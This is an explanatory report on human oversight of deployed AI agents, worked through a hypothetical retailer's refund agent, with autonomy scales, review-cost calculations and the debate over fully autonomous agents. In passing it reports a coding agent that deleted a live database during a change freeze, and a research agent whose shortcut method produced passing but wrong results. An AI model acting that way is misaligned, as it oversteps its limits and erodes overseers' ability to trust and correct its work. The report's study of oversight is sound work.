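# Human Oversight of AI Agents in Use: How Much Is Needed, Who Is Responsible and How Failures Are Contained

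## AI agents in use and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools such as code, web browsers or payment systems. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the same kind of system that produces a chatbot's answers. The model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out, often without a person checking it first. Programmers use agents to write and repair code. Companies use them to answer customers and update databases, and some people now let agents handle their email or shopping.

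Anthropic and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) both acknowledge that "AI agent" has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, applies the term to any AI system with tools that let it act. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written for organisations that deploy agents, uses a slightly narrower definition that requires some independent planning and action, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

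Human oversight means supervising an agent so that people notice its failures and deal with them. This is awkward to arrange because an agent is useful largely to the extent that nobody has to attend to each step. IMDA accepts that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". It kept that sentence when it revised the framework on 20 May 2026, a revision reported by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Somebody therefore has to decide where human attention goes.

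### From goal to result

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to settle 10,000 refund requests a month. The average refund is $60, and the agent decides 1% of the requests wrongly. The agent also emails customers and edits their records.

That makes 100 wrong decisions a month, worth about $6,000 if they are of average size. Some are payments to people with no valid claim, and others are refusals of valid claims, which never appear as a loss in the accounts. A wrong email or an error in a customer's record can also do damage that has little to do with the $60.

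For example, a customer writes to a retailer that her coffee grinder arrived cracked and asks for her money back. Long before, the retailer had instructed its agent in writing to settle refund requests under the returns policy. The model interprets her message using that instruction and plans its steps: find the order, check that it falls inside the return window, look at her photo, decide whether to grant the refund, pay any refund due, reply to her and update her record.

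The model then makes tool calls, which are structured requests that name an operation and supply the details, such as an order lookup with an order number. If the agent has permission for the operation, the surrounding software, called the harness, runs it and returns the result to the model. The model uses the result to choose its next step, and the loop repeats until the job is finished or something stops it.

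Suppose the lookup shows that the customer ordered the item 33 days ago and received it 28 days ago. The policy allows returns within 30 days but doesn't say whether to count from the order or the delivery. Unless the retailer has specified this elsewhere, the model's output determines whether she gets a refund. Here the agent counts from delivery, refunds the $60, sends an email and marks the item as damaged on arrival. The result is a closed request and a log of the steps.

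Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, call the distance between what a person asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. A person can step in at several points along the way:

- Before the start, a manager can write the missing rule about dates, cap the amount of a refund or withhold access to the payment system.
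- At the plan, an employee can read the proposed steps and change them.
- During execution, an employee can approve the payment before it goes out, or watch the run and stop it.
- At the result, an employee can read the log, correct the record and put the payment right. The email has already gone.

Human oversight is harder at some of these points than at others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides the same sequence into specification, action and inspection, and argues that oversight is hardest during the action phase. Its example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she is again making every decision herself and gains little by delegating. If she looks only at overall patterns, she learns of some harms after they have built up. The paper concludes that more of the oversight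 should move to the rules she sets beforehand and the inspection afterwards. The argument is philosophical, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. It fits an agent that takes small individual actions, such as issuing a $60 refund, better than one that moves large sums.

### How this differs from checking a chatbot's answer

An employee could instead ask a chatbot whether the same customer qualifies for a refund. She would read the answer before paying or refusing, so a bad answer does no harm until she acts on it. The refund agent may pay the customer before anyone reads its decision.

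She also still chooses the method, at least for everything after the answer. A user who gives an agent a goal hands over that choice along with the work. Passi and Singh describe this as delegating discretion as well as action. In a case from their fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper procedure was to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the final figures fell within tolerance and the researchers at first marked the run as correct. The lead researcher later called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

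The refund agent could go wrong in the same way if it paid every damage claim without opening the photo. Its decisions would usually be right as long as most customers were honest, so a reviewer who checked only the outcomes would miss the problem.

Checking an agent's method means reading its log, and logs are long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to produce the names of two cities.

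### Who is involved

The developer builds the agent or the model inside it. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to work, here the retailer. The user gives the agent its tasks, as the retailer's customer service manager does by assigning it the queue of requests. The overseer is a person whose job includes watching, approving, correcting or stopping the agent. The user and the overseer are often the same person, as when a programmer asks a coding agent for a fix and then reviews the change.

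Several companies may share the developer's role. IMDA distinguishes firms that make models, firms that sell agent systems or platforms for building them, and firms that supply the tools an agent connects to. The retailer might buy its agent from a vendor that built it on another company's model, then connect it to a payment provider that does no business with either company.

The customers fit none of these roles. Their messages trigger the agent, but they did not choose it and cannot change its instructions. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish affected people from whoever delegates authority to an agent and from the human operator who approves its actions or takes over. They argue that people in the customers' position need separate ways to be informed, object and obtain a remedy.

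Zhu and Cai also treat an agent as a configured system made up of a model, a harness, the environment it acts in and the person or institution that delegates authority. They cite research on coding agents in which changing the interface altered performance while the model stayed the same. For the retailer, this means that the refund agent's safety depends on its permissions and its stop button, if it has one, as well as on the model.

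*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and attributes what users could know, see, stop and undo to both the model and the way the agent was set up for use. The incidents can show which controls people lacked when something went wrong, and many of those controls are the responsibility of the developer and the deployer. Because the collection leaves out runs that went well, it can't be used to work out how often agents fail.

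### In the loop and on the loop

Human in the loop means that a person must approve or complete an action before it takes effect. For example, the $60 leaves the account only after an employee clicks "approve". Human on the loop means that the agent acts without approval while a person monitors it and can step in. In this case, the payments go out while the employee watches them on a screen and can halt them.

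Both arrangements can apply to the same agent. The retailer might require approval for large refunds and only monitor small ones. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that grades agents by the role left to the user, argues that how far an agent works without its user is a design choice, separate from how capable it is. A very capable agent that has to consult someone before each action still has little autonomy.

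Users also change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newcomers. They moved from being in the loop, approving each action, towards being on the loop, monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but it counted interruptions rather than the errors people caught.

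Writers use both "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. Anthropic estimates that 73% of the tool calls its business customers' agents make have a human in the loop "in some way", which is a much weaker condition than a person approving the action. Baum and colleagues describe a variant of on-the-loop oversight in which a person sets limits before the system runs and need not watch it at all, and they note that other researchers have coined "human over the loop" for much the same thing. Passi and Singh call human in the loop "a shallow picture of oversight", because it suggests that putting a person somewhere in the process is enough. When a vendor promises a human in the loop, a buyer should ask which actions wait for approval and what the approver can see.

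People can rarely approve everything an agent does. IMDA's examples of actions that may need a human checkpoint include payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletions. If the retailer's staff had to approve these actions for every request, they would review up to 10,000 payments a month and at least as many emails.

### Agents in late 2026

Agents that act on a person's own accounts are now a consumer product. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Dots can send email and make purchases, depending on the access the user grants, and they ask for approval before sensitive actions. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to subscribers paying $20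 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta and a startup called Instinct sell competing agents.

Large companies are ahead of smaller ones in scaling AI agents. In the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

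Software is still the main field in which AI agents are used. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, published in February 2026, software engineering accounted for almost half, and no other field for more than a few per cent. The sample covers one supplier and gives extra weight to work done in many small steps, such as coding. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to a later Anthropic study, and Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

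Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the sampled actions irreversible, citing an email to a customer as an example. The refund agent sends such an email with every request it settles, so the low average across all agents is weak evidence about this one.

Growing use of agents has not meant steadily less supervision. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on two surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat. They asked organisations that deploy agents whether they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. The share saying yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The drop may partly reflect who answered, and the figures combine practice with plans, but they do not support the idea that firms are simply giving up oversight.

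Public information about AI agent products is incomplete. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including the control people have over each one, because basic questions about such systems had no clear answers.

### What a deployer must answer, in order

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes that a team justify, before building an agent, why something simpler will not do. An agent suits a task that is open-ended and depends on unstructured information. The team should also have checks that reveal when the agent is going wrong before it causes harm, and be able to specify in advance how it will limit the harm.

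Some of the requests in the retailer's queue fail that test. A rule and a few lines of code can handle the return of an unopened item within the return window. For many other requests, a language model could read and sort the message, and fixed software could do the rest. An agent is easier to justify for requests that involve cracked grinders, photos and disputed dates.

If the retailer goes ahead, these are the questions it faces:

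1. Which requests need an agent at all?
2. For each kind of action (paying, emailing, editing a record), what must a person do, and when?
3. What goal, limits and escalation rules will the agent work under, and who writes them?
4. Where a person reviews the agent's work, will that person catch the mistakes?
5. When the agent fails, who can stop it, how far will the damage have spread, and how much of it can staff undo?
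6. Who answers for what happened: the developer, the retailer or the employee?
7. What does the law require, and who pays for the harm?
8. What evidence would justify less supervision, and what would bring it back?

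## Choosing how much human involvement each action needs

Once the retailer knows which requests need an agent, it has to decide what a person must do for each kind of action, from doing the work themselves to reading a sample of the results afterwards.

More human involvement does not always make an action safer. Having an employee approve hundreds of payments a day costs money and delays customers, and she may stop reading the requests closely. Her review is most useful when a mistake would be serious and she has a fair chance of catching it.

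### What the scales of autonomy measure

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate undersea vehicles remotely, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels for dividing a decision between the operator and the computer. At the lowest levels, the computer at most suggests what to do. At level 5 it acts if the operator approves (a human in the loop), and at level 6 it acts unless she stops it in time (a human on the loop). From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it has to tell her.

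Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, because a single number for the whole job cannot show which part the computer has taken over. The refund agent acquires information when it looks up the order and analyses information when it examines the photo. The retailer could automate both functions fully, leave the decision to an employee, and have ordinary software make the payment she chooses.

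Most people know levels of automation from cars. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sets out six levels, numbered 0 to 5, based on who drives and who must take over when something goes wrong. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road constantly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains that at Level 3 the car does all the driving under limited conditions, such as slow traffic on a divided highway, but the driver has to respond when it requests help. SAE defines these roles by what the design expects of people, so a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. Similarly, an AI agent product can have an approval step without anyone reading what they approve.

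For AI agents, the most widely borrowed scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the 2025 essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. Its five levels are:

- **L1, operator:** the user plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- **L2, collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice.
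- **L4, approver:** the agent contacts the user only when something blocks it or a consequential action needs sign-off.
- **L5, observer:** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

This scale measures how much the user takes part, not how much damage the agent could do, which depends on its tools. The essay gives the example of an agent that runs all day unattended but can only use a calculator, so it has high autonomy but can affect very little. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels for regulated industries, applies the same distinction to undoing mistakes. The designer chooses whether a person must approve an action, such as a payment, but requiring approval does not make the action easier to reverse. That depends on the action itself and on how practical it is to undo.

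Scales also differ in whether they grade what an agent can do or what it is allowed to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which higher autonomy comes with more general capability. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil rate capability and permission separately. Under their method, a reviewer deciding how much freedom to give an AI system first rates its capability, which sets the highest level that can be permitted. She then lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the team must redesign the system. The researchers expect most real applications to stay within the lower three of their five permitted levels, where people still do the work, make the decisions or supervise the agent's steps.

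### How current products rate

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* applies the L1 to L5 scale to its 30 products. Chat assistants that wait for the next prompt after each set of actions rate L1 to L3. The five browser agents rate L4 to L5, and two of them give users no way to take part once a task has begun. Business platforms for building agents rate low while an employee designs an agent, because the employee sets its triggers and limits. The finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an event such as a new email.

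A single product can also span more than one level. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4 and needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, is rated L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. The Index is based on public documents, demonstrations and developers' corrections, not on tests of how the agents behave. Its data stop at the end of 2025, so newer products such as OpenAI's Dots are missing.

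Other methods use more than the documentation. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and risk of operating the agent itself. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest testing the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adding human help level by level until it succeeds often enough. That test would be useful to a buyer, but it measures the least help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to the design choice their essay set out to measure.

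Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of its customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. This pattern runs against what a risk-based approach would suggest. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper bounds, because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

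### Why the level belongs to the action

ChatGPT Agent's range of levels makes sense if each action has its own level. The agent browses on its own but stops for approval at the checkout, so an average level would describe neither action accurately. SAE similarly assigns a level to the driving feature in use, which lets one car operate at different levels on the same trip.

Agent software already lets organisations vary the level of human involvement. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats autonomy as a setting in the harness that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that deployers match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

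Some companies nevertheless rate whole systems. Zheng and colleagues give each application one permitted level, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's internal agents by risk, uses the L1 to L5 scale in much the same way. A single rating is easier for lawyers and risk managers to apply consistently. A more serious reason to look at the whole system is that harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn that such combinations are hard to prevent because an agent's actions are unpredictable.

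The refund agent has to read customers' records and send email. Neither is dangerous alone, but together they could let it send a customer's home address to a stranger. A list that rated only single tool calls would miss this risk. Anthropic's data have the same gap, because the company sees its customers' tool calls one at a time and cannot reconstruct the sequence.

The retailer can deal with this by treating the combination as a single action, "send private data to someone outside the company". It should also separate actions that share a name but differ in size or setting. Zheng and colleagues compare two agents that both execute commands. One commits a change to a code repository, where the change can be undone because earlier versions survive. The other sends commands to an industrial chemical process, where the effects can't be undone. With these refinements, assigning a level to each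 kind of action works well. A rating for the whole system is still useful as a ceiling that no single action may exceed.

### Rating the actions

The retailer's list should start from the agent's permissions, because an agent with permission to delete records may one day delete them, whatever its job description. For each kind of action, the retailer then asks five questions:

1. How severe is the harm if the action is wrong?
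2. Can staff reverse it, how quickly and at what cost?
3. How soon must it happen, and is that long enough for a competent person to review it?
4. Would anyone notice the mistake?
5. Who else does it affect, and did they agree to the risk?

For the refund agent, the answers might look like this.

| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Time available | Would anyone notice? | Effect on others | What a person does |
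|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Very low | Nothing to undo | Seconds | Yes, in the log | Slight | Nothing in advance |
| Pay a refund | Depends on the amount | Money is hard to recover | Days | Seldom | Slight | Approves large refunds |
| Refuse a refund | Low to moderate | Easy, by paying later | Days | Only if the customer complains | The customer bears the loss | Checks a sample and all appeals |
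| Edit a customer's record | Low to moderate | Easy if the old version survives | Days | Seldom | Possible later errors | Checks a sample |
| Send private data outside the company | High | Impossible | Days | Perhaps never | Severe for the person exposed | Does it herself, if at all |
| Change the returns policy | High | Possible, but past decisions stand | Weeks | Slowly | Every customer | Decides it herself |

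Reversibility matters most in deciding how much human involvement an action needs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper about AI agents that write, protect and test software, also ranks it first, because an error that somebody can undo is only a setback. The paper describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes. The instruction to leave the system alone did not protect the data, but a stored snapshot made recovery possible.

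*Builder, Defender, Breaker* turns similar ratings into an explicit rule. An agent may act on its own only if the action is quick to undo, does little harm when wrong, allows an independent check and relies on information that an attacker cannot manipulate. If an action could do serious harm or is hard to reverse, and there is time for review, a person must approve it. If there is no reliable independent check and an attacker could manipulate the information, the agent may only advise. If an action is too urgent for approval, such as blocking a suspicious login, the agent acts within limits that a person set in advance, and somebody can halt it.

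Manipulation is a risk for the retailer too, because the customer writes the message and supplies the photo. A photo of a cracked grinder is hard to verify and can be faked. If the retailer applied the rule strictly, the agent would only advise on damage claims and an employee would make every decision, even for a $10 item. The paper leaves the organisation to define "low" and "high", and its subject is security, where one mistake can do serious damage. For refunds, the retailer needs a way to decide when an action is large enough to justify an employee's time.

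### When a review pays for itself

The basic rule is to compare the loss a review prevents with its cost. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's action is wrong, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong actions the reviewer stops), *L* the loss from a wrong action that goes through, and *R* the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. With review, the loss occurs only when the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* + *R*. The reviewed action is cheaper when

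*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*.

Suppose an employee paid $30 an hour takes three minutes to check a refund, so each review costs $1.50. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and she catches half of its errors, a review stops a wrong refund 0.5% of the time. Assuming the retailer loses the full amount of any refund paid wrongly, a review saves more than it costs on average when the refund is above $300 ($1.50 ÷ 0.005).

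Reviewing an average $60 refund costs $1.50 and prevents an expected loss of 30 cents. Checking all 10,000 requests would cost $15,000 a month to prevent about $3,000 in losses. On a $1,000 refund, the same three-minute review prevents an expected loss of $5.

The threshold moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Agent's error rate | Reviewer catches 20% | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 80% |
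|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,500 | $600 | $375 |
| 1% | $750 | $300 | $187.50 |
| 5% | $150 | $60 | $37.50 |

Few organisations know their reviewers' catch rate, and it may be much lower than they assume. The retailer should therefore treat $300 as a starting point and measure both rates.

The retailer can also do better than a single threshold by reviewing difficult requests at a lower amount than the rest. Errors are likely to cluster in these requests, such as those with disputed dates or unclear photos. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 requests are difficult and contain half of the 100 errors. Their error rate is then 5%, and a review is worth its cost from $60 upwards. Among the other 9,000 requests, the error rate falls to about 0.56% and the threshold rises to $540. Using both thresholds gets more from the same hours of employees' work.

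Two adjustments make the rule more realistic. First, *L* should include only the money that staff can't recover. If they usually get back half of a wrong payment, the threshold doubles to $600. Second, reviewers block some correct actions, which adds to the cost of review. If the employee wrongly blocks 2% of valid refunds and each mistake costs $10 in complaints and rework, the average review costs about 20 cents more, and the threshold rises from $300 to about $340.

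### Where the rule fails

The rule works best for frequent mistakes with a known cost and is much less useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose the refund agent could email every customer's order history to strangers, at a cost of $20 million. If this happens once in a million requests and a reviewer would stop it half the time, a review is worth $10 per request, well above what it costs. If it happens once in ten million, a review is worth $1, which is less than it costs. At 10,000 requests a month, the retailer would expect one such disaster about every 8 years under the first estimate and every 83 years under the second, too rarely for its logs to show which is right. The average also ignores the risk that a single loss could bankrupt the company. The retailer should take away the agent's permission to send bulk email instead of estimating the probability.

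*L* has to include the customer's loss as well as the company's. A manager who took *L* from the company's accounts would never review refusals, because wrong refusals do not appear there as losses. Some harms, such as wrongly accusing a customer of fraud or revealing her new address to an abusive former partner, have no agreed dollar value. Where an action could harm someone's safety or rights, a dollar threshold should not decide whether a person reviews it.

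The calculation also treats each error as a separate event, but software repeats its mistakes. Suppose 60 of the agent's 100 monthly errors come from one misreading of the return window. An employee who finds the pattern can have it corrected, which prevents about $3,600 of wrong decisions a month rather than the $60 counted in the formula. A few early reviews of each kind of request are therefore worth far more than the rule implies. A change of model could also suddenly raise the error rate and make a threshold based on last month's figures far too high.

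The agent's and reviewer's errors can also be correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this by dividing the share of the agent's real output that is both wrong and approved by the share expected if the two failed independently, which is the agent's error rate times the share of planted errors that the reviewer misses. A ratio above 1 means that the reviewer tends to miss the mistakes that the agent makes. For the retailer, 0.5% of decisions would be undetected errors if the two failed independently. If the true figure were 0.8%, the ratio would be 1.6, the employee would be catching only 20% of the agent's actual errors, and reviews would be worth their cost only above $750.

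This matters most when the reviewer is another AI model. The same paper reports an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three programs written by coding agents cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. A second model can help, but a buyer shouldn't assume that models from two vendors make different mistakes, because vendors train on overlapping public data.

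Finally, many small actions can add up to a large harm while each stays below the threshold. If 1,000 people learn that a certain kind of edited photo always gets a claim approved, and each claims $250, the retailer loses $250,000 without triggering a single review. The retailer needs to track total losses per day, per customer and per type of claim. A person should investigate an unusual total even when every payment in it is small.

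### Actions that always need a person

These failures are the main argument for a fixed list of actions that an agent may never complete alone. The list is most useful where the rule's inputs are least reliable. It is also easy to audit, and a manager under pressure to clear a backlog cannot use an optimistic estimate of the error rate to justify an exception.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists decisions that people must make, most of them about the system itself. People must decide on any change to what the system is supposed to do or to the limits it acts within. They must also decide whether to accept a remaining risk, retrain or replace a model, disable a safeguard, or sign off on an incident. The paper argues that any check compares an agent's work with a stated requirement, so it cannot reveal that the requirement is wrong. Somebody also has to answer for the system and be able to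 stop it if its internal checks fail. None of this requires a person to approve individual actions.

Longer lists of actions that need approval are harder to justify. If the retailer's list included all payments, an employee would have to review every small refund, and the volume could make her careless about the few that deserve her time. Anthropic makes a similar argument against rules that require approval for every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in the answer, but the refund example supports the same conclusion. The objection is weak when the list is short and covers only rare and serious actions.

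A list also works only if something recognises the actions on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this as an open problem, because an agent told to ask before doing anything consequential may misjudge what is consequential. Having the harness enforce the list is safer. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes software hooks that run a check whenever the agent calls a particular tool, without depending on the model's judgement. Such hooks can easily check amounts and recipients, but checking whether an email effectively accuses someone of fraud is harder.

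A reasonable list for the retailer would be short: changing the returns policy or the agent's own limits, sending private data outside the company, emailing customers in bulk, permanently deleting records, closing an account for suspected fraud, and issuing very large refunds. Everything else can follow the ratings and the break-even rule.

### The debate over full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face want a firmer limit. They argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints".

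Their scale grades agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which functions to run and, higher still, how long to keep going. At the top, it writes new code and runs it. They then consider how each step affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as the range of help an agent can give, but for privacy, safety and security, they find that the risk simply rises.

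The last step matters most in their argument. At the steps below it, developers decide which functions exist, so they can block an agent from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code can create functions that nobody foresaw. The authors see many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit in taking that step, and they prefer agents that leave people some control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

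One difficulty with the prohibition is how the paper defines a fully autonomous agent. Its text refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", but the top level of its scale covers any model that creates and executes new code. Claude Code does that routinely, though by default it asks for approval as it goes. It would count as fully autonomous on this scale, while its user would be an approver or something more active on the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang. The prohibition is much more plausible if it applies only to agents that can escape the limits people set.

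Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that the risks of an L5 agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they see two possible exceptions. One is when human involvement might make the result worse, for example because the information is too complex for people to follow. The other is when the agent runs in a sandbox, an environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would also allow agents to do some narrow tasks without human involvement, such as removing duplicate security alerts, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

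Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work), which supporters of full autonomy hope will help with problems such as climate change and hunger. That seems right, since few of the hoped-for benefits require that nobody be able to intervene. Their general claim that risk rises with autonomy is less well supported, because they reason from published descriptions of agents and don't measure rates of harm. The missile alarm is good evidence for keeping people in charge of an irreversible decision with enormous stakes, but it has little bearing on whether a person needs to approve a $60 refund.

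Much of the disagreement disappears if autonomy is set separately for each action. An agent can look up orders with nobody watching and still need approval for a large payment. But Mitchell and colleagues have identified a weakness in this approach. It starts from a list of what the agent can do, and no such list exists for an agent that writes and runs arbitrary code. The retailer can only list the systems and data that the code can reach, so control depends on whether the limits on that access hold. Even the critics of a blanket prohibition keep some human control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the human observer an off-switch, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lets no agent change its own limits.

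## Setting goals, limits and escalation rules before the agent acts

The level of human involvement determines when a person steps in. Between those points the agent works alone. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps on a single task. If the retailer's refund agent takes six steps per request, it takes 60,000 steps a month. An employee who spent ten seconds checking each step would need 167 hours, about a full-time job, and would still learn little about whether the steps made sense together. Most of the retailer's control therefore has to come from what it writes before the agent starts and what it changes after seeing the results.

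Engineers faced a similar shift when computers began to run machinery. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) described a supervisor who plans the work, teaches the computer by giving it commands, monitors what it does, intervenes in emergencies and learns from experience. He also listed a separate step, discovering that the computer had failed or finished, which later versions include in monitoring.

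For the retailer, planning and teaching mean choosing the agent's task and writing its instructions. Monitoring and intervening happen while it runs, and learning comes from reading the log. Sheridan had in mind "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots". The refund agent is hard to watch closely, but its instructions take only minutes to change. Baum and colleagues use the five functions to argue for moving oversight to the time before and after the agent acts.

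### The written agenda

Baum and colleagues propose what they call anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions the agent will work under. She later reviews what the agent did, revises the agenda and runs the agent again.

Managers already delegate to employees in much this way, setting goals and constraints and then judging the results. But employees also learn much that nobody writes down, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. An AI agent has not absorbed the habits of the workplace, and correcting it in conversation may not change what it does next time, so the agenda has to include much of what a manager would leave unsaid with an employee.

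An agenda has four kinds of content:

- purposes, including which one comes first when they conflict
- boundaries on the actions, tools, data and people the agent may involve
- considerations, meaning the values and commitments to weigh when the rules do not settle a case
- escalation triggers, the conditions under which the agent hands a decision to a person.

The triggers put a human back in the loop while the agent is running, so the agenda supplements live intervention.

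In the paper's example, an agent handles the research-group leader's correspondence. Over a week, it turns down several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot already being taken. Most of the refusals go to students seeking supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice and their requests clash with older appointments. The leader cares about supervising her students but never thought to write it down. Approving the refusals one by one might not have helped, since each looked reasonable. She finds the problem by reviewing the whole week together, and can then add supervision to the agenda as a commitment that ranks above routine meetings.

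Rules written in advance also need exceptions. The leader may be happy for the agent to decline unsolicited media requests, but still want to hear from an old collaborator who is now a journalist. Baum and colleagues argue that no list could cover every case, so the agenda should record the reasons behind its rules and mark the questions she has left open. They expect her to revise it after a working day, after a longer period that reveals patterns, and whenever her role changes.

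This also requires the software to preserve reasons and exceptions, keep a log that a person can compare with the agenda, and apply revisions promptly. A log of a million justifications does not meet the second requirement, even if every justification is correct, because no human could read it.

### Control from a distance

A person who writes an agent's agenda is usually absent when the agent acts. The most developed philosophical work on whether she can still be in control is about autonomous weapons. Some critics of these weapons insist that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Others think that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch.

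Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, take a position between the two. They hold that control can work at a distance, and that being in the loop does not guarantee it, since an operator may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. But they doubt that following procedures is enough if commanders do not understand what the weapon can do. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

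Tracking requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or the facts did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that distinguished photos of wolves from photos of huskies without error. Most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, and the software had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A refund agent that approved long, polite messages and refused curt ones could similarly score well, as long as honest customers happened to write politely.

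Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. The driver may be incapable of careful judgement when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

The same person needs both kinds of understanding. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that the refund agent misreads blurred photos but consider its use the retailer's responsibility. The customer service manager accepts that complaints will come to her but believes the agent reads photos well. Neither meets the condition. The vendor can fix this by disclosing the weakness, or the manager can test the agent on blurred photos. Baum and colleagues cover only a single person overseeing one or more agents and leave institutions to later work, so a company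 that uses their account should name one person as the owner of the agenda.

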